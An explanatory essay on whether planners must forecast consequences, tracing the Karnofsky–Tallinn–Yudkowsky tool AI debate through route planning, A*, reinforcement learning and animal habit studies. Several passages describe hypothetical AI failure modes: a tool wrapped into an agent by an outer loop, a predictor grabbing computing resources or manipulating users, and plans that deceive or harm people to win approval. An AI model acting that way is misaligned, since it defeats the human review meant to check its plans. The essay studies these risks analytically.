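# Whether making good plans already requires predicting what the plans will do

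## The tool AI debate and what "predicting" can mean

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a course of action that leads from a given situation to a goal. Some planners carry out the plans they find, as the software of a self-driving car does. Others only give the plan to a person. This second arrangement is called tool AI, and its appeal for safety is that people decide whether to act on the plan. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued about it with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, and then with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Despite their disagreements, all three assumed that a planner chooses among plans by working out what each would lead to. Whether that is true affects how much knowledge a tool needs and how much its users can check.

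### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a route planner is looking for a way to get a driver from home to the station. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including which junction the car has reached, the time and the traffic. An *action* is something the driver can do in a state, such as turning left. The same action can have different results on different days, so each action has *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. A *plan* describes actions meant to bring about a goal and is drawn up before anyone carries them out. A *score* is the quantity the planner uses to rank plans.

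Suppose two roads lead to the station. The bridge road takes 20 minutes when the bridge is clear and 50 when it jams, which happens one morning in five. The ring road always takes 28. If the planner scores roads by average travel time, the bridge road is better, because it averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 minutes. If the planner instead scores them by the chance of catching a train that leaves in half an hour, the same travel times and probabilities favor the ring road, which gives a 100% chance compared with 80% for the bridge road.

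Both answers are *open-loop plans*, which the planner fixes at the start and does not revise as results come in. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for each state, so it can react. Suppose a sign five minutes from home shows whether the bridge has jammed, and a driver who turns back there reaches the station 33 minutes after leaving home. The policy "take the bridge road, but turn back if the sign shows a jam" averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 33 = 22.6 minutes, which is faster than the average for either road chosen in advance.

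Neither score counts the noise outside the houses along the bridge road. A plan's *side effects* are the outcomes that its score does not count. *Indirect effects* are changes that follow from an action's direct effects and do not appear in any list of those direct effects. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example from route planners. Large numbers of drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze, which changes the traffic and sometimes makes an area much worse to drive in.

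### A planner that only reports

Karnofsky raised the idea in a phone call with Tallinn on 10 May 2011. They were discussing whether the Singularity Institute's research on making superhuman AI safe was likely to be useful. The call and the emails after it make up Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after different actions, its makers could have it report the answer instead of acting on it. On 13 May he wrote this as a two-line program that calls a function named `prediction_function` on some data and a hypothetical action, then prints the result.

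Two days later he compared the system to Google Maps, which gives directions but does not drive the car. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions and shows what following them would lead to, and the user can add constraints and ask again.

The fuller program came on 18 May. It starts by building a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, from what the user says they want. Then it loops over all possible actions. For each action it calls `prediction_function` to get an outcome, applies the utility function to that outcome, and keeps the action if the number beats the best so far. At the end it reports the leading action, with a display of its predicted consequences. In one line:

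a* = the action a that maximises U(predict(a, D))

Here D is a fixed body of data, predict returns the outcome of an action, and U is the utility function. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him.

Tallinn named the prediction function and gave his reasons over the following weeks. One was that anybody could write a short outer loop, a "master function", that uses the predictor to maximise some quantity and carries out the results. He had already given the example of a program that makes repeated queries about which data packets to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that such an extension would be "probably though not definitely" trivial.

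The other reason concerned the predictor itself. By June the two had agreed that they were discussing a full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tallinn defined as a system that does every intellectual task better than the best human teams. The pseudocode put all of that ability in one function call. On 22 June Tallinn called the function "a rug", with all the potential issues swept under it. He meant that the calculation might affect the world while it ran, for example by tapping into additional computing resources or producing manipulative answers. He called these side effects too, though they come from computing a plan, while the noise on the bridge road comes from carrying one out.

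Karnofsky did not see the danger. He replied the same day that any program that compares several courses of action has to work out what each would lead to before anyone takes it, and that the human brain does this without interfering in anything. This was the closest either man came to stating their shared premise outright, and Tallinn did not challenge it. The exchange ended with a disagreement about odds. Tallinn thought there was a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, free of side effects and never used to build a different kind of AGI.

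### The public argument of 2012

Karnofsky raised the matter publicly in May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The part about tools, which circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose either version of the second. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence can always be separated in this way, so that it considers possible actions and scores each one before executing any.

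The wording had changed slightly since 2011. The pseudocode computes an outcome and then scores it, while the essay describes scoring only actions and mentions outcomes only in the summary. Karnofsky describes Google Maps as scoring routes on factors such as distance, which a program can read off a map, and likely traffic, which is a forecast. The essay therefore leaves more room than the pseudocode for a planner that scores without forecasting, though Karnofsky didn't discuss this difference and may not have intended it.

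Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied later that year. Part of his answer criticized the loop, because no real route planner tries every route. It would use something like A* search, which always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. For harder problems, the difficulty lies in the search, so perfect forecasts do not make planning easy. He illustrated this with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can say exactly what a given turn will do, yet researchers needed about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve the cube from any position.

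He also counted four components that the pseudocode leaves unexplained: a way of working out what the user wants, a *world model* that gives the consequences of actions, a method for finding good plans without trying them all, and a way of explaining the result to a person. A world model, in the usual technical sense, is a representation that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Yudkowsky expected a tool and an agent to resemble each other far more on the inside than on the outside, and he described both as containing a world model.

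Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry about the risks, and that the tool–agent distinction was a likely candidate, but that he had changed his view after getting to know the field.

### What hung on the premise

If planning includes forecasting, a tool already contains whatever knowledge of consequences an agent would need, and the two differ only in what happens to the output. The tool's safety then depends on nobody writing Tallinn's outer loop and on users reading the report before they act on it.

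Both conditions may be hard to maintain. Branwen points out that if human review takes up half the time of each decision, no improvement in the software can make the whole process more than twice as fast, so competitors have a lasting incentive to drop the review. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants the one that uses the available resources most effectively, and the most effective resource may be the AI itself. The tool could then correctly answer with a plan in which it is no longer just a tool.

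Suppose the premise is false, and a system can make good plans without predicting what they would do. This would not obviously help the case for tool AI. Tallinn's loop would work just as well, since it needs only effective actions, not descriptions of their effects. The users would lose the most, because Karnofsky's case for safety depended on a person looking at the predicted consequences and being able to say no. A planner without forecasts could show that person little more than a plan and a score.

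The question came up again when Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not act, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They grant that a user could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and feeding it the observations that follow each action, which is Tallinn's loop. The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes predicting the consequences of actions from choosing predictions for the effects that making them will have.

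### Three senses of "predict"

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes planning as reasoning "aimed at predicting which sequence of actions will be most successful". This wording is natural but ambiguous, because someone can predict that the bridge road will be a better route than the ring road without predicting anything that will happen on either.

An *explicit forecast* is a computed description of what would happen if someone carried out the plan. For the bridge road, it might say that the car reaches the bridge at 8:10 and, with probability 0.2, gets stuck in a jam there for half an hour. In Karnofsky's code, `prediction_function` returns a forecast of this kind.

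A *value estimate*, such as "26 minutes", is a number for how well an action or plan will turn out, with no description of what will happen. Karnofsky's code computes its number from an explicit forecast, but an app could instead average the recorded door-to-door times of past trips on each road. If one in five trips on the bridge road ran into a jam, its average would be about 26 minutes, even though nothing in the app represents a jam or a bridge. *Model-free* methods in AI, so called because they have no explicit world model, learn from experience in a broadly similar way. Karnofsky's loop would still report the same road if it used the app's averages in place of the prediction and utility functions and kept the lowest number.

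A *recoverable forecast* is a prediction that an observer can extract from a planner's choices, whether or not the planner computes it. Suppose an app shows only the road it has picked. An observer tells it that a third road is open today and takes exactly t minutes, then repeats the request with different values of t. The app picks the third road when t is below 26 and the bridge road when t is 26 or higher. The observer learns that the app treats the bridge road as a 26-minute road, but learns nothing about jams, because the app would make the same choices if the bridge road took 26 minutes every morning.

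To learn how likely jams are, the observer has to change the goal. They can close the ring road, ask for the best chance of arriving within half an hour, and let the third road run over a level crossing that is open with a known probability q. A planner that handles this goal well will switch between the bridge and the third road at q = 0.8, which is the chance that the bridge is clear. The app that stores only averages has the right number for the earlier goal but cannot work out the chance of arriving on time.

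Any of the three can occur without the others. A traffic simulator that predicts the queue at the bridge but recommends nothing produces explicit forecasts without value estimates. Karnofsky's two-line program of 13 May was also a predictor with no planner attached. The averaging app has value estimates but no explicit forecasts. An app might also forecast and display the noise outside the houses on each street, but leave noise out of its score. The noise forecast then couldn't be recovered from the roads the app picks, because it has no effect on them.

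Suppose a card taped to a taxi's dashboard reads "bridge before 7:30, ring road after". The card computes nothing, yet a passenger can infer from it that the bridge tends to jam from 7:30. Karnofsky observed in his 2012 objection that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, as to any set of actions, even though no single parameter drives the software. Inferring forecasts from choices calls for the same caution, because the inference holds only if the observer is right about what the choices were meant to optimize. The passenger assumes that the dispatcher who wrote the card wanted to save time, but the dispatcher may have wanted to avoid a bridge toll that starts at 7:30.

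## The case that ranking plans is forecasting their results

The assumption that Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky shared rests on a short argument. People follow a plan because of what they expect it to bring about, so it seems that nobody could tell a good plan from a bad one without some view of what each would lead to. In steps:

1. What makes a plan good or bad is what would happen if someone carried it out.
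2. When a plan could turn out in several ways, its score is the worth of each outcome multiplied by the chance of that outcome under the plan, added up over all outcomes: score(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × worth(outcome).
3. Ranking plans correctly means putting them in the order of these scores.
4. The probabilities P(outcome | plan) are forecasts, so any planner that ranks plans correctly is ordering forecasts of their results.

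Parts of this argument had already come up in the tool AI debate. In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky insisted that a computer "must be able to estimate the consequences of an action" before performing it. Yudkowsky listed a world model among the parts that the pseudocode left unexplained. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, came closest to step 1 in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a post about Karnofsky's essay. Nesov wrote that a plan's expected consequences are a natural basis for measuring its quality. He allowed that a planner might score plans another way, but thought this could make it harder to specify what a good plan is.

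### How much a ranking needs

The formula in step 2 contains exact probabilities, but a correct ranking can get by with much less. Take a new pair of routes. Route A crosses a bridge and takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. Route B always takes 40. If p is the chance that the bridge is open, route A averages

30p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 30p minutes,

which is below 40 only when p is greater than 2/3. To rank the two routes correctly, a planner has to place p on the correct side of 2/3, and it needs to know nothing more about p.

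Suppose the true chance is 0.95. A planner that estimates 0.7 is far off, but it still recommends route A, as it would with the exact figure. Now suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the planner estimates 0.65. This estimate is much closer, but it leads the planner to recommend the wrong route. The mistake adds only one minute on average, because route A averages 39 minutes at 0.7 and route B averages 40. In general, choosing the wrong route adds |30p − 20| minutes on average, where p is the true chance, so a small error in the estimate can lead to the wrong choice only when the routes' average times are close.

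The planner does not have to store p. The app that averages past trips only needs to find that route A's average is below 40, which for these routes is equivalent to p being above 2/3. Anyone who knows the travel times and sees the app recommend route A can infer that it treats the bridge as open more than two-thirds of the time. The argument therefore shows that a forecast can be recovered from a correct ranking. It does not establish Karnofsky's stronger claim that the computer itself has to estimate consequences, because steps 1 to 4 describe what a correct ranking contains, not how the planner arrived at it.

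Step 2 also involves a choice, because averaging is just one reasonable way to score a plan. A driver who must not spend more than 45 minutes on the road should take route B no matter how unlikely a closure is. That driver needs to know that the bridge might close, but not how often it does.

### Plans judged on other grounds

Step 1 has exceptions. A route that goes the wrong way up a one-way street is illegal whether or not the driver meets another car, and a planner can see this by checking a map. People also reject plans because they cannot follow them. But such grounds usually rule out some plans without settling which of the rest is best, as when a driver wants the fastest of the legal routes.

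Some of these grounds also depend on consequences. Whether a plan is clear, for example, depends on how its readers will understand it. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined a superintelligent tool that judged a summary good if people in the future would agree it was good. The top plan might then be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans". Another plan might turn the tool into an agent that rewires people's minds until they agree. A standard that ignored human reactions would avoid this, but Armstrong expected that it would give no weight to anything it left out, such as human autonomy. Nesov similarly commented that if a plan's score depends on how people respond to seeing it, the effects of showing it become part of what the planner optimizes.

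Plans are often hard to judge just by reading them. *DecoupleSearch* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by planning what to look up and then searching for it. The system uses learned value models to rank the candidate plans and the search results. When the researchers replaced either ranking with a random pick, performance fell, but it fell less for plans. They explain that a search result can be checked for the answer, while a plan offers "no obvious patterns to determine its effectiveness". The smaller drop for plans is what we would expect from step 1, but it could also have occurred because the candidate plans were all about equally good.

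### Where forecasts enter A* search

A* search, Yudkowsky's more realistic alternative to Karnofsky's loop, shows which forecasts a working planner uses. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it and illustrated it with the shortest road route between two cities. The program keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each place n a number:

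f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the remaining distance to the goal. In their example, h is the straight-line distance. At each step, the program explores the place with the lowest f by looking up the roads out of it and adding the places they lead to. It stops when the place with the lowest f is the goal.

Suppose one road from home leads to X, 10 km away, and another leads to Y, 6 km away. The station is 5 km from X and 14 km from Y in a straight line. That makes f(X) = 15 and f(Y) = 20, so the program explores X first, although Y is nearer home. It finds a 7 km road from X to the station, which gives a complete route of 17 km. It then stops, because no route through Y can be shorter than 20 km. It has ranked every route through Y below the one it found without examining any road out of Y.

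The program uses forecasts in two places. First, it looks up the roads out of a junction to find where each would take the driver and how far that is. This lookup is a world model, and each use of it is an explicit one-step forecast, which A* treats as exact. The second forecast is h, a value estimate that can be poor. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* returns a shortest route as long as h never exceeds the true remaining distance. This is because, until the program finishes, its list always includes some place on a shortest route whose f is no greater than the length of that route, so the program will explore that place before it accepts a longer route.

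The proof holds even if h = 0 everywhere. In the example, the program would then explore Y before X and still find the 17 km route. But an estimate that is too high can make the program miss the shortest route. If h(X) were 12, f(X) would be 22, and the program would explore Y first. If Y had a 15 km road to the station, the program would find a 21 km route and stop there.

*After 15 Years of a Sleeping Beauty* (2026) shows how much work a better estimate saves. It compared A* with h = 0 against A* with two estimates of the remaining cost. On a standard test problem in which a robot mixes drinks, the search generated about 6.2 million states with no estimate, 5.6 million with the simpler estimate and 1.0 million with the better one. The plan had a cost of 90 in all three cases. Over thirteen smaller problems, the better estimate cut the total from 505,388 states to 26,729. On one further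 problem, however, the program failed to compute the better estimate within ten minutes, while A* with the simpler estimate finished after generating only 61 states.

Road lengths are fixed, but travel times depend on traffic, so a planner that scores routes by time has to forecast how long each road will take. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicts the travel time of candidate routes suggested by a separate system. The network divides a route into stretches of about twenty short road segments and predicts the travel time of each stretch for a car entering it now, or 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes from now. The program uses the predicted time for one stretch to work out when the car would reach the next, and so which prediction to use there.

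This is close to the planner Karnofsky had in mind when he compared his tool to Google Maps, but its forecasts contain little detail. The network predicts how long a stretch will take without directly forecasting the speed of the traffic on it. The developers also found that a single prediction for a whole stretch worked better than adding up predictions for its segments, because the errors can accumulate. In cities like Sydney, the network produced over 40% fewer badly wrong arrival times than the earlier system.

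### Order without exact values

Step 3 requires only a ranking, which can stay the same when the scores change. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't affect the ranking. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that a search explores only places on one best route if and only if, at every step, the next place on that route has a strictly lower f than everything else on the list. This condition doesn't require h to equal the true remaining distance.

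A search can return a needlessly long route even when its values of h, the remaining distances, are exact. Greedy best-first search, a relative of A*, uses h alone and ignores the distance already covered. Suppose one road runs 10 km from home to a junction 1 km from the station, and another runs 2 km to a junction 3 km from the station. Greedy search picks the first junction because it is closer to the station, and returns an 11 km route instead of the 5 km one.

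Chrestien and colleagues then trained neural networks on solved problems from eight domains, teaching some to estimate the remaining cost and others to put states in the right order. The largest difference was in an elevator-scheduling domain, where A*, given five seconds per problem, solved 36% of the test problems with the cost estimates and 91% with the ranking. Part of this gain came from the training data, because the ranking networks were also trained on states just off the solution path. A ranking network trained only on the states on the path, as the cost network was, solved 75%. The differences in other domains were smaller. On the largest sliding puzzles, the figures were 32% with the cost estimates and 39% with the ranking, and with greedy search the two methods tied on some of the easier domains.

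How exact the numbers must be depends on how the planner uses them. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) points out that a pure ranking cannot be used directly in A*, which adds h to a distance g and so needs both in the same units. Chrestien and colleagues dealt with this by training their A* networks to order the sums g + h. A* solved 49% of the largest mazes with these networks and 37% with networks trained for greedy search.

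These results correct the argument but do not refute it. A planner does not need exact scores, but Chrestien and colleagues note that computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the planning problem itself.

### Exact prediction without a good plan

Even if ranking plans requires forecasts, forecasts may not be enough to find a good plan, as Yudkowsky argued with the Rubik's Cube. Karnofsky's loop could perfectly predict the result of any sequence of turns, but it would have to check every sequence. Each step allows 18 turns, three for each of the six faces, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of twenty turns. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 400 million years.

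The slow progress towards the twenty-move proof shows how much work remained even with perfect prediction. According to *God's Number is 20*, when Michael Reid proved in January 1995 that one position of the Rubik's Cube needs 20 moves, the best proof guaranteed only that 29 were always enough. Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved in July 2010 that 20 are always enough. They had to account for some 43 quintillion positions, which they split into about 2.2 billion sets.

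Larger cubes are harder still. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy, 2017) proves that finding shortest solutions for cubes with n squares along each edge belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. For the ordinary cube, Yudkowsky attributed the difficulty to the lack of a perfect way to measure the distance between two positions, and later progress supports him. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to estimate these distances. The network guides a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of promising positions at each step. This system and DeepCubeA, an earlier learned solver, both had exact rules for what each turn does, but more than 98% of the new system's solutions were as short as possible, compared with 60.3%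 of DeepCubeA's.

Given the exact distance to the solved cube, a program could solve it by repeatedly making any turn that brings the cube one move closer. A defender of the argument could correctly reply that this distance is a forecast too, but that changes what "forecast" refers to. Karnofsky's prediction function returns the result of a given action, whereas the distance is the length of the shortest plan from a position. Working it out exactly is itself a planning problem. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael similarly wrote of A* that finding the true value of f "may be the main problem of interest".

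## The case that good plans can be made without forecasts

Even if a correct ranking of plans implies forecasts, the planner may never have computed them. People often act well without working out what will follow, as when a commuter takes the usual train or a cook follows a family recipe. Several kinds of AI system similarly draw on stored plans, fixed rules, experts' examples or past rewards, without having to compare descriptions of what each plan would lead to.

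### Reusing plans that worked

A case-based planner keeps a library of plans that have worked before. When it gets a new goal, it looks up an old plan for a similar problem, changes whatever doesn't fit and stores the result. Kristian Hammond's program CHEF did this for Szechwan cooking. When asked for beef with broccoli, it could take its recipe for beef with green beans and swap the vegetable. Hammond explains in *CHEF* (1986) that the program files each successful plan under the goals it satisfies and the problems it avoids. Looking up a plan therefore largely replaces comparing the results of different plans.

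Swapping ingredients can go wrong. Beef gives off liquid in the pan, which makes broccoli soggy if the two cook together. CHEF therefore stored its failures too, indexed by the features of a situation that predict them, and used them to anticipate the same problems in later plans. This is a forecast, but it covers only the kinds of failure the program has already had.

The method also works with much larger libraries. Serina describes a later planner, OAKPLAN, that retrieves and adapts plans from a library of more than ten thousand. In the worst case, reusing a plan is provably no more efficient than making a new one, so the benefit depends on the library holding a plan for a similar enough problem. It also depends on the world staying the same, because a stored route won't show that the city has since closed a bridge along it.

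### Rules and imitation

Another approach is to give the system a fixed response to each situation. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, defended this approach in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), arguing that robots could behave competently without a central model of the world. His group's robot Herbert collected drinks cans from offices. One part of the robot steered it until it faced a can and then stopped the wheels. The part that moved the arm received no message about a can and began to reach when the wheels stopped. The robot had no expectation to revise if somebody took the can away in the meantime.

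Brooks later said that he had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but accepted "representations which are partial models of the world". *Intelligence without Representation*, a 2020 retrospective that shares its title with his essay, quotes this correction to critics, who often took him to be rejecting all internal representation.

Herbert acted competently, but it didn't draw up a plan. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) comes closer to showing that plans can be made without forecasts. The universal plans it proposes start from a goal alone and give a reaction for every situation the planner has anticipated, whereas a traditional planner starts from one known situation and commits to one course of events. Which part of a universal plan the robot carries out depends on its environment.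 The driver's policy of taking the bridge road but turning back at a jam sign is a small example. A driver can follow it without any view on whether the bridge will jam.

Such plans can become very large. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström studied universal plans that are both compact and quick to use, meaning that the space and time they need grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. They proved that such plans cannot meet even the weakest of three standards of completeness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely. Without the limit on size, a plan could be a table listing an action for every situation, but for the Rubik's Cube it would need some 43 quintillion entries. Without the limit on time, the plan could be a rule to plan afresh at every step, which would again raise the question of whether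 planning requires forecasts.

Rules also make it harder to write a plan out in advance, because a rule gives the action only for the driver's current situation. To print a full list of turns before the driver leaves home, a program needs a one-step forecast of which junction each turn leads to. It can avoid forecasting only by giving the driver the whole set of rules.

Imitation avoids this problem. Developers collect records of experts' choices in each situation, or whole plans that experts wrote, and train a system to produce what an expert would probably have produced. The system learns to predict the expert's choice, not its result. A network trained on the routes of experienced taxi drivers could learn when to avoid the bridge without learning anything about jams, and it would copy the drivers' goals along with their choices. If a small mistake puts the system in a situation the experts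 never faced, their examples offer little guidance.

### Language models as retrieval

Language models learn from far more examples, including recipes, travel itineraries, project plans and repair manuals. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues that this explains the plans they write. His paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls them "n-gram models on steroids", after a simpler kind of model that predicts the next word from the few words before it. It says they are good at "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct a likely continuation word by word, whereas a database looks up an exact record. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study from his group, similarly described their main strength as finding patterns rather than simulating what would happen in a model of the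 world.

Retrieval and planning can produce the same text, so GPT-4's improvement over earlier models on planning problems could mean either that it planned better or that it had more text to retrieve from. To test this, Kambhampati's group disguised the names in the problems, which made retrieval harder but left the logic unchanged. A planner that works from the logic should do as well as before. *LASP* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that performance dropped, even for GPT-4.

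Kambhampati based this view on models from 2022 to 2024, and the drop is evidence about those models only. He concludes from it that the models cannot plan by themselves, whereas a supporter of planning without forecasts would point out that retrieval often yields a usable plan on familiar problems. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper from his group, proposes that language models suggest candidate plans and that separate programs with a model of the domain check them, so forecasts are still made at the checking stage.

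### Training on approval

Developers can also train a planner on people's ratings of its plans. In a common method, readers see two plans for the same goal and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each plan a number R that accounts for these choices:

P(reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the numbers are equal, the formula gives each plan a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's number is higher by 1, A's chance is about 73%. The developers then train the planner to write plans that get high numbers.

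If the readers judge plans only on paper, nobody carries out a plan during this process. The reward model learns to estimate the readers' approval, which tracks results only as well as the readers can foresee them. Take route A again, which takes 30 or 60 minutes depending on whether the bridge is open, and route B, which always takes 40. Suppose the bridge is open on 60% of mornings, so that route A averages 42 minutes. Readers who believe it is open on 90% of mornings will expect route A to average 33 minutes and will prefer it. The reward model will learn their preference, so the planner will recommend the slower route, and it will do so more reliably with more ratings from the same readers.

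Ratings that people give after carrying out a plan would correct this mistake, though they cost more to collect and arrive late for long projects. Without them, training can favor whatever makes a plan look good to a reader, such as detail or a confident tone. This matters for tool AI because Karnofsky's safeguard was a person who reads the plan before acting on it. If the planner has learned to produce plans that appeal to such readers, their approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good.

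### Learning values from rewards

Model-free learning uses results instead of opinions. Its best-known form is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the learner takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each action, the program corrects one entry:

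Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ is the state just reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the action now appears to be worth and its previous value in the table. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap the program closes.

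*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of research on two kinds of decision making, explains the purpose of the max term. To measure the true error, the learner would have to wait for all the later rewards. It uses its own estimate of the next state's value instead, so it can learn from every step. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) don't appear in the update, which uses s′ only to look up one number. A model-free learner can therefore identify the action with the higher estimated reward but, as *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* points out, keeps no record of the state that the action leads to.

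Suppose a learner can choose between two actions, each of which ends the trial. The first always gives a reward of 10. The second gives 0 or 20 with equal chance. There is no next state, so the update just moves the action's old entry part of the way towards the latest reward. If α = 0.1 and the second action's entry is 10, a reward of 20 raises it to 11 and a reward of 0 lowers it to 9. If α shrinks as 1/n, where n counts the times the learner has tried the action, the entry is exactly the average of the rewards so far, and over many trials both entries settle at 10.

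This table is as good as it could be for a learner trying to maximize its average reward. It correctly treats the two actions as equal, and if a third action always gave a reward of 9, it would correctly rank that one last. But it doesn't show what will happen on the next trial, or even that the second action never gives a reward of 10.

Dolan and Dayan call the entries predictions because the entries estimate future reward. The case for planning without forecasts is therefore most plausible when limited to explicit forecasts.

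### Whether the forecasting happened earlier

A defender of the forecasting view can reply that all these systems rely on forecasts made beforehand, often by someone else. For rules this is often true. Schoppers had a planner build his universal plans from descriptions of the robot's possible actions. The planner worked out the consequences in advance and stored the answers as reactions. Similarly, the taxi drivers whose routes a network copies may have learned to expect jams, and the readers who rate plans are trying to imagine how each would turn out.

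The reply works less well for trial and error. Nobody has to predict the reward from the second action, because the learner can try it many times and see the results. Past rewards are a guide to the next one only if rewards keep coming in the same proportions. The learner depends on that stability, but it can do so without having predicted what will happen.

The learner's table doesn't show which action is better if the goal changes to getting a payment of at least 15 on a single trial. The first action has no chance of meeting this goal and the second has a 0.5 chance, but both still have an entry of 10, so no calculation on those two numbers can separate them. An action that pays 15 two times in three and nothing otherwise would also have an entry of 10, though its chance of meeting the new goal is 2/3.

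Q-learning can handle the new goal if it starts again with either new trials or a saved log of the old ones. The programmer counts each payment of 15 or more as 1 and every other payment as 0, and after enough trials the entries approach 0 and 0.5. A planner that had stored the possible payments and their chances could have calculated these values at once.

Some learners fall between the two. A learner with a *successor representation* stores, for each state or action, how often it can expect to visit each later state, and it stores the worth of those states separately. When the worth of a state changes, the learner multiplies the stored expectations by the new worth to get new values without further trials. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows that a learner can build up these expectations with the same kind of error correction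 that Q-learning applies to rewards. So trial and error can produce forecasts as well as values, and how well a learner handles a new goal depends on which of them it kept.

### Devaluation experiments with rats

Psychologists have given animals a similar test since the early 1980s. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and then see whether the rat still presses. The rat should press less if it was pressing because it expected that food, but it should keep pressing if it had learned only that pressing is worthwhile, as an agent using the Q-learning table would.

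Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first clear positive result in 1981. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the design. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind for free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. When the lever came back, rats that had turned against the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't have discovered then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The difference must have come from what they already knew.

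According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), the rats in these experiments had each earned 100 pellets, the first 50 at one per press and the other 50 at an average of one per nine presses. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, all at one per press. He injected half of each group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the food. In a test where pressing the lever delivered no food, the injected rats with 100 rewards pressed significantly less than rats that still liked the food. The injected rats with 500 rewards pressed about as much as those that still liked it. When the lever delivered food again, both injected groups pressed less than the others. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the food, but this made no difference to their pressing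 in the test without food.

Dolan and Dayan interpret the contrast as a shift from model-based control, which works out where actions lead, to model-free control, which uses stored values. The number of rewards alone does not explain the shift. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio schedules, where every press has the same chance of producing food, with interval schedules, where food becomes available only after some time has passed. After the same amount of training, only the rats on ratio schedules responded to the devaluation. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports habits after about 360 rewarded presses with one method, but none after about 1,054 with another, in which presses were rewarded only while a tone sounded and half of the tones brought no food. When Bouton's group made every tone bring food at least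 once, habits did form. He suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

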